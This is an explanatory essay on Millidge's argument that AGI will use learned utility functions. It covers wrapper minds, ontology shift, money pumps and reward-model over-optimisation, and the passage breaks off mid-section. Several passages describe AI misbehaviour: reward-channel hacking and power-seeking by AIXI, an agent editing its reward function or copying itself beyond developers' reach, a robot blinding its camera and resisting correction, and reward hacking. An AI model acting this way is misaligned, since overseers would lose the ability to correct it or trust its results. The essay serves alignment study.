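# Beren Millidge's "AGI will have learnt utility functions" and values shaped by training data

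## The essay and the terms it depends on

"AGI will have learnt utility functions" is an essay by Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience. It is about where the preferences of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come from. An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Millidge holds that nobody can hand-write a rule that correctly scores every situation a capable agent might meet or imagine, at least for the complicated goals people would want to give it. Millidge concludes that any AGI people build will judge outcomes with a function it has learned from examples, and that later experience can change that function for better or worse.

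The essay first appeared on Millidge's blog on 26 November 2022 as "AGI will have learnt reward models". On 25 January 2023, Millidge crossposted it under its present title to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI safety. The crosspost presented the essay as work done at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The new title replaced "reward models" with "utility functions", and Millidge treats the two as practically the same thing, though some readers distinguished between them.

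### The wrapper mind

Much of the writing on AI risk pictures a superintelligence as the maximiser of a single goal that never changes. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) called such an agent a wrapper mind. It has general abilities to plan and solve problems, and around them an outermost loop that steers everything towards one goal, which nothing inside the agent can revise. An earlier post by the same blogger, also from June 2022, had asked why anyone should assume that an AGI's goal is fixed. People are the only known beings with human-level intelligence, and their goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval.

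A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty. As nostalgebraist describes it, a wrapper mind would have the powers of the thirty-year-old, and eventually far more, but would use them all to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might fully understand that the idea was confused, but it would have no way of wanting a better one.

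The replies to that post already contain most of the dispute that Millidge entered. Vladimir Nesov thought the crux was that an AGI that is not a wrapper mind might still build or become one, because consistent pursuit of a goal is the efficient way to use resources. A commenter called lc doubted that wrapper minds are hard to make. Given an oracle that can answer any question, one could repeatedly ask which action would produce the most paperclips and then run that action. Quintin Pope agreed that this works if the oracle already exists, but did not think that values can be separated so easily from the search for effective plans. Pope argued that training a system to be good at pursuing many goals would likely produce a system that has many goals. Millidge also suspects that the loop is the easy part, and questions the component that does the scoring.

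### The loop, step by step

Millidge writes the wrapper mind as a few lines of Python-like pseudocode, a class named WrapperMind with one endless loop. Each pass through the loop runs as follows.

1. The sensors return an observation.
2. The agent combines the observation with its previous picture of the world to get an updated state, which includes estimates of things it cannot currently see.
3. From that state it generates candidate plans of action.
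4. Its world model simulates where each plan would lead. Each simulation is a trajectory, a predicted course of future events.
5. It scores every trajectory and finds the highest score.
6. It executes the plan behind that score.

Step 5 uses the utility function. A second short routine calls `self.utility_function(trajectory)` on each trajectory and returns the plan with the highest value.

Nothing in the loop ever writes to that function. New observations change the state, and through it the plans and the predictions, but the agent only reads the utility function. This is what makes the goal fixed. It also makes the goal modular, since any planner would work with any utility function so long as the inputs and outputs fit together. (Millidge identifies this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.)

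The utility function also has to score futures that have not happened. The environment doesn't score imagined events, so the agent needs an internal function that returns a consistent number for any future its world model generates. Millidge calls this a utility oracle, and in Conjecture's version of the essay he criticizes the standard picture for assuming that the agent has one. He proposes replacing it with a learned function, $u_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is a state and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that a learning process fits to examples of states paired with utilities. The environment or the designers supply the examples.

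### Utility, reward and value

Suppose someone bakes bread for a family that marks each loaf out of ten. The mark is a reward: a number that arrives after the act and changes how the baker works next time. The baker's guess at the mark a loaf would get, including a loaf nobody has baked yet, is a reward model. A value function estimates all the marks to come from a given position onwards, usually with later ones counting for less:

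$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, the $r$'s are successive rewards and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Feeding the sourdough starter earns no mark today, but a kitchen with a healthy starter has a higher value than a kitchen without one. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state or history of the world, with higher numbers for those more preferred. The baker's utility function might rank the family's health above any number of tens, and would then sometimes rank outcomes differently from the marks.

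Millidge uses "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably, on the ground that for any finite utility function over states one can design a reward function that represents it, and the reverse. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how far this is true. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), then some utility function $u$ reproduces them in expectation. Getting a reward out of it is trivial in one sense: at each step, pay the agent the amount by which that step raised $u$. But a reward of that kind can depend on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get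 more reward, normally wants a reward it can compute from the latest step alone. That exists only if the preferences meet a fifth axiom, which comes to this:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Putting a step $t$ in front of any history $h$ adds a fixed amount and scales the rest by a discount between 0 and 1.

The baker's preferences can easily break this rule. Suppose one loaf a day is better than none, two are worse than one, and nothing in view while making the second loaf shows that the first exists. If doing nothing is worth zero, one loaf is worth $r$, a positive number. Two are worth $r + \gamma r$, which cannot be less than $r$, so no reward for baking a loaf captures the preference. If a bread bin is in view, the problem goes away because the two bakings no longer look alike. Millidge's equivalence likewise holds only if the state includes whatever matters about the past.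 The state in the WrapperMind loop is meant to do that, though this requires a lot of an agent's memory.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The loop describes an agent that searches through plans each time it acts. Many machine learning systems produce their answers without any such search. In a companion post, Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge borrows a distinction from Bayesian statistics to separate the two. Direct optimisation looks for the best action at the moment of choice, solving

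$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s, a)$$

afresh for each situation $s$. Amortised optimisation does its work beforehand. It takes a set of situations $s_i$ with good answers $a_i$ and fits a function $f_\phi$ to them,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures the error. When a new situation arrives, the system just computes $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The word has its accounting sense: the learner pays a large cost once and spreads it over many cheap uses.

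In chess, a program that searches the tree of possible moves needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, and it keeps improving as it gets more. A purely amortised player would instead have to see millions of games. Even if both had unlimited computing power, the searcher would find the best move, while the amortised player would find the best possible summary of its data, which may not contain that move. Conjecture's post applies this distinction to the idea of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. A better model of today's text would better imitate what people today would guess such a book contains.

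Real systems mix the two. AlphaGo, the Go program, used a trained network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and used the results to guide a search. People seem to do something similar, acting from habit most of the time and planning when a problem is new and worth the effort. Millidge expected AGI to be a mostly amortised hybrid, though he said he was highly uncertain.

If that guess is right, the WrapperMind class does not closely resemble the systems people will build. *orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of a later post by Millidge, makes this point about agents that learn a policy directly from reward. These agents do not divide neatly into a world model, a goal and a planner. A policy that is excellent under one reward function may be very bad under another, so nobody can simply swap the goal. Machine learning tends to favour such agents anyway because they need much less compute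 to run.

The missing oracle is a problem for amortised agents as well as direct optimisers. Millidge says both need a learned reward function, and that direct optimisers are in some ways worse off because they must score any hypothetical their world model produces. A planner that searches hard against an imperfect scorer also tends to find the scorer's mistakes. A direct optimiser uses the reward function while acting, whereas an amortised agent needs it during training and its finished policy does not consult it. In a video game the environment computes the reward, so the problem does not appear. Events in the outside world come with no such numbers, so someone has to supply them, and Millidge thinks that only a learned function will do for a complicated goal. An amortised agent that keeps improving itself would also have to keep enlarging its reward model to match its growing picture of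 the world.

### Two objections about terms

One commenter on LessWrong thought that Millidge had conflated several distinct concepts. On this commenter's account, reward is a signal that updates a learner, and a value function predicts future reward and helps with the updating. A reward model is part of the agent's world model, and the agent can use it for purposes other than getting reward. For example, a person who declines a sweet because eating it would reinforce a bad habit is using a prediction about reward to avoid that reward. A utility function is an observer's numerical description of the trade-offs an agent makes, and it may or may not be a good description. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx draws a related distinction between reward and value in natural minds. On this view, the mind uses reward signals as evidence about a basic value, which it tries to estimate and optimises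 for.

This does not affect Millidge's doubt about hand-written goals, but it divides the essay's conclusion into two claims. The first is that training an AGI in the open world requires a learned function to give out reward. The second is that the trained agent contains a learned function that it uses to score its plans. The first could be true of an agent for which the second is false, and where both are true, the two functions need not agree. This matters for one of the essay's more hopeful suggestions, that developers could correct an AGI's values after deployment by giving it the right data. Better data can repair a reward model, but the repair changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses that model when it plans, or if training starts again.

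The other objection concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, which Millidge uses as the standard example of a wrapper mind. A commenter on Conjecture's crosspost, who allowed "a decent chance" of being confused, argued that AIXI has no utility function. It receives reward through an input channel, alongside its observations, learns to predict both, and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

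The commenter was right. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor what the environment rewards. It considers every computable possibility for each, initially treating simpler ones as exponentially more likely, and updates with experience. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) likewise describe AIXI as covering only agents that maximise an external reward signal.

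AIXI's aim never changes, even though it has to learn what counts as good, so it supports Millidge less than it first appears to. It can revise its beliefs about what earns reward, but not its aim of getting as much reward as possible through the channel. The worry in the blog post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* is that it would hack the channel if given the chance. Wyeth and Hutter add that it would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give. A wrapper mind can therefore have a learned reward function. Darcey, a commenter on nostalgebraist's post, had wondered about a similar case, an agent ordered to maximise some object and to learn from people what the word for it means. Millidge's contrast with wrapper minds holds only if the data change what the agent is after, and not just its estimate of some quantity that was fixed from the start.

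AIXI can be given an actual utility function. An earlier proposal, described in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replaces the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter develop the idea rigorously for any continuous utility function $u$ over histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. The WrapperMind is therefore mathematically sound, but the proof assumes that $u$ is given, and Millidge doubts that anyone could write it down.

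## Can a complex goal be written in by hand?

Millidge tests the idea on a paperclip maximiser, an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the far future. This goal can be stated in one English sentence, but Millidge argues that nobody could turn it into working code. His argument and the conclusion he draws from it have six steps.

1. A planning agent has to score futures it has only imagined, so its utility function must work on something inside the agent.
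2. That input is either the agent's observations or its internal estimate of the state of the world.
3. No hand-written rule over observations captures a complex goal.
4. No hand-written rule over the internal state does so either.
5. So a capable agent with a complex goal will use a utility function learned from examples.
6. Experience can change a learned function, so such an agent is not a wrapper mind.

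Millidge admits that he cannot prove it is impossible to write in a complex goal by hand. Steps 3 and 4 rest on a thought experiment about one goal, which he uses to illustrate the difficulty.

### The paperclip dilemma

The function's output is easy to specify because it is a count of paperclips, but its input is hard to specify. If the function reads the agent's observations, the programmers must specify what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors, and nobody knows that. Even a perfect paperclip detector would count only the paperclips in view. The score would fall whenever the agent looked away from its paperclips, so it would do best to sit and stare at them. The agent may also add a new kind of sensor or switch one off for repairs, and the code would then receive inputs that its programmers never planned for.

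The limited view is probably the easiest of these faults to fix. A function that takes the whole history of observations as input could still count the paperclips the agent saw last week. But it would have to estimate what had happened to them since, which amounts to having an internal model of the world.

The function could instead read the agent's internal picture of the world, which can include paperclips the agent cannot see. An agent with new sensors can learn to translate their readings into the same picture. But this approach runs into ontology shift, a change in the concepts the agent uses to represent the world. Suppose the agent starts with a list of solid objects, and the programmers write code that counts the entries marked as paperclips. After a year of studying physics, the agent replaces the list with a model of fields in which no single entry corresponds to a paperclip. The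 code may still run, but it no longer counts paperclips. Millidge thinks a much bigger difficulty is that, even if the agent's concepts eventually settled down, the programmers would have to know at the start how a future superintelligence would represent things.

In a footnote, Millidge considers writing the utility function in human concepts and translating it into the agent's concepts. If the agent learns the translation from examples, he thinks the result is essentially a learned utility function with an extra part, though it may be easier to keep consistent.

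The dilemma applies to bad goals as much as good ones, and Millidge suspects that much of what people find hard about alignment is the difficulty of giving an AGI any utility function. He thinks someone could still build a wrapper mind with a mangled, inconsistent function, and that it might take over. In his view, the risk depends on how much the mangling harms the agent's abilities and on how heavily the agent discounts the future, because an agent that does not discount has much more reason to seek power.

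In chess and Go, programmers write the goal by hand. The rules fix what a position is and what counts as a win, and nothing the program discovers will change either. This can work even when some information is hidden. A poker program can average over the hands its opponent might hold, because it can work out what each one is worth. The open world, by contrast, has no known list of possible states. Even in chess, a program that looks several moves ahead must evaluate unfinished games. IBM's Deep Blue did this with a hand-made formula based on the pieces and their positions, while AlphaGo used a learned value function. Programmers still wrote AlphaGo's goal by hand, and only its estimate of progress towards that goal came from data.

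### Two earlier proposals

A decade before Millidge's essay, two proposals for idealised agents defined utility over a model of the world instead of over observations. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) responded to the problem of agents that could delude themselves, for example by putting a screen with a pleasant picture in front of their own cameras. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its past observations and actions, then calculates utility from that model. The agent gains nothing from the screen, because the screen changes what it sees but not what its model contains about the world behind the screen.

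This deals with the observation half of the dilemma, and Hibbard acknowledged the difficulty of the other half. The model does not exist until the agent has learned it, so the designers can only describe what they care about, and the agent must later match that description to some structure in the model. Because the description makes assumptions about the environment, Hibbard accepted that the method would fail in arbitrary environments, but he expected it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. Millidge worries that this matching might fail after an ontology shift.

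The other proposal is *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, also from 2012. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. In the variant, the utility function $U$ takes in a program $q$ and the agent's actions $y$, and the agent acts so as to maximise

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, y_{1:m})$$

The sum covers every program that fits what the agent has observed so far. $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits, so shorter programs count for more. $y_{1:m}$ are the actions the agent would take over its $m$ steps of life if $q$ were the real world. Hacking the camera is pointless because $U$ scores what happens in the program, whether or not the agent sees it.

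In a sense ontology shift disappears as well, because the agent considers all possible programs from the beginning and learning only rules some of them out. But $U$ must be able to find the paperclips in any program, including programs based on physics that nobody has thought of. According to the post, $U$ only has to compute everything that happens and rate how desirable it is, but that task includes nearly all of Millidge's problem.

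Even a fully specified $U$ can lead an agent to a bad outcome. Suppose an immortal agent gets nothing if it chooses $a$ forever, and $1 - 1/n$ if it first chooses $b$ at step $n$. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. The post excludes such cases by requiring $U$ to be continuous.

### From a learned function to a changing one

Step 6 is weaker than the steps before it. Developers could train a utility function on examples, stop training, and put the result into the WrapperMind loop. The function would then be learned but fixed. One commenter on the crosspost agreed that utility should be learned but thought someone could perhaps still build a wrapper around it, though less efficiently.

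Millidge's reply is that ontology shift threatens a frozen utility function just as it threatens a hand-written one. He expects an agent whose utility function cannot grow to eventually stop becoming more capable. This gives developers a reason not to freeze the function, but they could still do it. The reason is also weaker if the function's inputs are fairly stable, such as descriptions in ordinary language.

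*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training itself might push agents towards a fixed goal. The author imagines a process, such as evolution or the step-by-step adjustment of a neural network, that keeps correcting an agent by some criterion $R$. In a narrow environment, habits are enough, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without pursuing a goal. But in a sufficiently varied set of environments, any collection of habits will fail to satisfy $R$ somewhere, so only an agent that explicitly aims at $R$ will keep doing well. Where resources are scarce, an agent that uses any of them on other goals will do worse, and the corrections will gradually remove those goals. The author did not expect real training to produce clean wrapper minds, only to move agents in that direction.

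The post's main critic replied that the post conflated how an agent's motivation is organised with what the agent is motivated towards. An agent that cares only about some $X$, but is smart enough to understand its training, can do as well on $R$ as an agent that cares about $R$, in which case the corrections cannot favour one over the other. The critic also suspected that the claim was a tautology, because it predicts nothing if every counterexample just means that the training was not varied enough.

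The critic also argued that an agent's own behaviour affects which corrections it gets. In the video game CoastRunners, a boat scored points when it happened to circle in a lagoon, so it kept circling and rarely got the chance to learn from reaching the finish line. Similarly, a chess program that has learned to protect its king will not discover a new reward for moving the king out among enemy pawns, because it never makes that move.

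The author then argued instead that any agent flexible enough to be an AGI needs machinery for inventing new strategies, and that training will mostly improve that machinery when it serves $R$. The critic thought such machinery would help with almost any goal. Humans evolved under selection for genetic fitness, but they can use their planning abilities for whatever they like.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument about which goal an agent would end up with. That doesn't help Millidge much, since an agent can be a wrapper mind even if it has the wrong goal. The critic's suggestion that an agent may settle on many overlapping goals helps Millidge more. If the agent endorses all of them and they never combine into a single ranking of outcomes, there is no single utility function to freeze.

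### Coded rewards and learned values

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), expects programmers to write an AGI's reward function in Python or something like it. He thinks AGI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, as he believes brains do. On his account, the human reward function sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and counts eating when hungry as good and pain as bad.

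Byrnes and Millidge are mostly talking about different functions, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. In the kind of agent Byrnes describes, the coded reward function scores what actually happens, while a learned value function evaluates the plans the agent is considering. Training shapes the value function to approximate the reward, but the two can differ on a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Usually the agent carries out the plan and the reward then corrects the value function. The correction comes too late if the plan was to edit the reward function, or to send a copy of the agent out of its developers' reach. An agent can also avoid the experience that would change its values, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

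Step 5 therefore holds for the values that guide planning, but not for every function in an AGI that scores things. This affects Millidge's hope of correcting an agent's values with the right data, because if fixed code keeps training the value function, new experience will tend to pull the agent's values back towards whatever that code rewards.

Byrnes also challenges Millidge more directly. He thinks the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If so, a short hand-written rule can produce complicated values through learning, without anyone having to describe those values in the agent's own concepts. But Byrnes does not know what those lines are, and he thinks nobody knows how to write a reward function that would keep an AGI from trying to kill everyone.

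### The money pump

Another argument is that a highly capable agent will have a consistent utility function regardless of how it acquired its preferences, because others could exploit it if it did not. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds C and has £10. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and £1, then A in exchange for B and £1, then C in exchange for A and £1. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it would get to what it holds, and it ends up with the C it started with and £7. The trader can then repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

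Millidge replies that full consistency takes too much computation, because the number of situations an agent would have to rank grows almost exponentially as its world gets more complex. He compares the demand for consistency to logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner instantly knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Real reasoners fall short of that and are rarely harmed by it. Finding a profitable cycle in a complicated set of preferences also takes the trader a lot of computation, and an agent can protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone it keeps losing to.

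In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Bales (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The coherence argument relies mathematically on four axioms, and Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate one of them, continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of C. That may be odd, but the agent does not face a guaranteed loss.

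Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every exploitable preference. A money pump does harm only if someone knows about the preferences and has the motive and means to exploit them. Such a person could often use fraud or better information instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce the cycle above even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet boards survive in fiercely competitive markets.

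Bales is more cautious than Millidge about computation. Maximising expected utility is computationally demanding, but that does not settle the question by itself, because an agent can sort situations into coarse categories or use less demanding methods that come close to maximising it. This still leaves a pressure towards approximate consistency, which Bales expects to be greatest in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

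None of this undermines step 5, because a learned function can be perfectly consistent. It matters more for step 6, because preferences that change over time are exploitable too. Bales gives the example of a democracy, where the preferences of successive governments can form the same kind of cycle. An AGI with drifting values would be exploitable in the same way, though democracies evidently function despite this.

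Bales's last objection is that some utility function fits any behaviour. Someone who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may look like the victim of a money pump, but perhaps they want a banana at noon, a carrot at one and an apple at two. So to predict anything about an AGI, we need to know what sort of utility function it is likely to have, and Bales suggests looking at current techniques for clues.

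### How consistent are language models?

Nobody hand-writes a ranking of outcomes into a large language model, so these systems offer a partial test of what training produces. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments the team asked each question ten times, and it also swapped the order of the options. It then fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to allow for noise, so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

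$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability.

Larger models fitted this description better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the quarter expected if choices were random. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities, and the team suspects this is because their training data overlap.

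Readers on LessWrong objected to the forced choices. One found that GPT-4o mini changed its choice between $30 and saving someone from a terminal illness when the options were swapped. The same reader thought that a model might be judging which piece of news is better, and that a stranger's recovery is not very newsworthy. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks "A" in either order is expressing indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices held back from the fitting. Indifference explains the car example well, but it is harder to believe that a model with sensible values is indifferent between $30 and a life.

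The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika later said that such ratios move much closer to one when models reason before answering.

The basic result also holds in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven of them in four subject areas, and the fits predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy. But it also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that the remaining cycles are noise around a single ranking. Sampling noise could not fully explain the cycles, which persisted when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A single ranking can predict most choices correctly and still miss a real pattern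 in the rest.

One obvious way to build a learned utility function is to have an agent use a language model to estimate what a person wants, but a related problem is that these estimates can be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, it should also estimate that £10 would make up the difference in a swap. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers, so the models fall well short of a utility oracle.

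Mazeika and colleagues also studied whether learned preferences stay open to change. They had models rate futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more averse to severe reversals. They note that this does not show models actively resisting change. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 comparisons, with answers from a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's preferences moved towards the assembly's, including in scenarios unlike those in its training. So more data can change a learned utility function, at least in a model of that size, though the aversion to such change was strongest in much larger models.

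## What happens when a planner searches against a learned utility function

A planner that searches hard tends to find the mistakes in a learned utility function, so Millidge describes it as an adversary of the reward model. The planner doesn't need to intend to cheat, because finding a strange plan that the reward model wrongly rates highly is often easier than solving the actual problem. These plans are usually off distribution, meaning outside the range of cases the reward model was trained on. Even with a perfect utility function, a planner will favour plans that seem to work only because the world model has some fact wrong.

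### What a high score is worth

Suppose the true values of an agent's possible plans follow a standard normal distribution, so the average plan is worth 0 and about two-thirds of plans fall between −1 and 1. The learned function scores each plan at its true value plus an error, which is independent of the true value and follows the same distribution. The agent picks the plan with the highest score.

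With 10 plans to choose from, the winner scores about 2.2 on average but is truly worth about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, it scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The true value is half the score because the two sources of variation are equally large. In general, if $V$ is the true value, $X$ the error and both are normal with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

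The plan the agent chooses has a lower true value than its score under the learned utility function, and the gap grows as the agent searches more. But searching more still helps, because the true value of the chosen plan keeps rising.

That changes if very large errors are much more common than very large true values. Suppose the true values are distributed as before, but the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically about 10 and the best true value about 3.2. Among a million, they are about 100 and 4.9. The top scorer is now almost always the plan with the largest error, and since errors are independent of true values, that plan is about as good as one picked at random. Searching ten plans still helps, because the errors are small enough for true value to affect which plan wins, but a huge search brings the winner's expected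 true value back towards 0.

### Measurements on language models

Over-optimisation means pushing a measured score so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels.

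They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, which is a simple form of direct optimisation. In reinforcement learning, training builds the proxy's preferences into the model in advance. They measured how far each method had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

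$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

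Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy failing outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, since they only make the gains smaller than the proxy predicts. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

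Gao and colleagues' formula also gives some support to Millidge's hope of correcting values with fresh data. Suppose developers retrain the proxy at $k$ evenly spaced points during reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add together, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this calculation, and they expected it to break down when the steps became very small.

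Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. With the $1/x^3$ errors above, a model could behave normally except in one response out of 10,000, where it exploits an error worth 100,000 points. Its average reward would rise by about 10, but the average true value would hardly change. The divergence would be less than 0.003 units, compared with 1.4 for best-of-ten sampling. The paper also considered an agent that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold. It proved that if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold brings the expected true value back to the average. If the errors are independent and light-tailed and true value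 has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the expected true value grow without limit.

The reward models they tested seemed to be the safer kind. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, and the strings were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce more than 13 units of divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed extreme errors.

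Light tails and independent errors should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because real errors are not independent of true value. To illustrate with a variation on one of their examples, suppose the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all extremely high scores then go to mediocre plans, and the expected true value of the top-scoring plan levels off at 1 as the search continues.

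Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent learns about them only through $M$ pairwise comparisons. If its policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from the original, its average gain in true reward is at most

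$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$ sampling, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. The square root fit better for larger proxies. Under the formula, ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

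This partly supports Millidge's claim that the accuracy of an agent's utility model limits how much optimisation power the agent can use. Aouad and colleagues derive such a limit on how much the designers benefit, but not on how much an agent can change the world while pursuing a high score that the designers would not endorse.

### Does the agent fall apart or pursue the wrong thing?

Millidge expects over-optimisation to be partly self-limiting. If a planner searches too hard against a poor utility model and finds plans that exploit the model's noise, he thinks the resulting actions will be incoherent rather than directed at some alien goal, so the agent will mostly undermine itself.

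A commenter on the crosspost called this "unfounded optimism". The best decisions according to any utility function are coherent, however badly the function matches what its designers wanted, so the agent would keep functioning but seek something bizarre. The commenter agreed that a function with enough sudden jumps might make an agent flail, but saw no reason to expect this in general. For example, AIXI with a suitable reward function could, at least in theory, consistently maximise something as crude as its own sensor inputs.

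The commenter is right if the function is fixed and the planner finds its maximum. But actual planners consider only some of the possible plans, so the result depends on the kind of error.

A robot that tidies a room might choose its plans by using a learned function to score predicted camera images. If the function overrates a few odd cushion arrangements in no particular pattern, the robot may find a different one each time it replans, because it considers a new batch of plans. It would then start moving the cushions one way and switch to another. Millidge predicts this behaviour, but a robot that searched thoroughly enough to find the same overrated arrangement every time could still pursue it steadily.

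Suppose the function scores images accurately, but the designers cared about the room. The robot can fool itself in the way Hibbard wanted to rule out, by taping a photograph of a tidy room over its lens. Every similar plan also gets a high score. Replanning does not help, because each new search finds the same opportunity. The robot also has a reason to stop people removing the photograph. This is an error about what to value, and it supports the commenter's position. The error is hard to notice in the training data if nobody ever tampered with the camera, because a tidy image and a tidy room always occurred together.

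In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of AI models' error was erratic. They gave models each task at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. A model has high bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and high variance if it picks a different wrong answer each time. The tasks included science questions and software repairs, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

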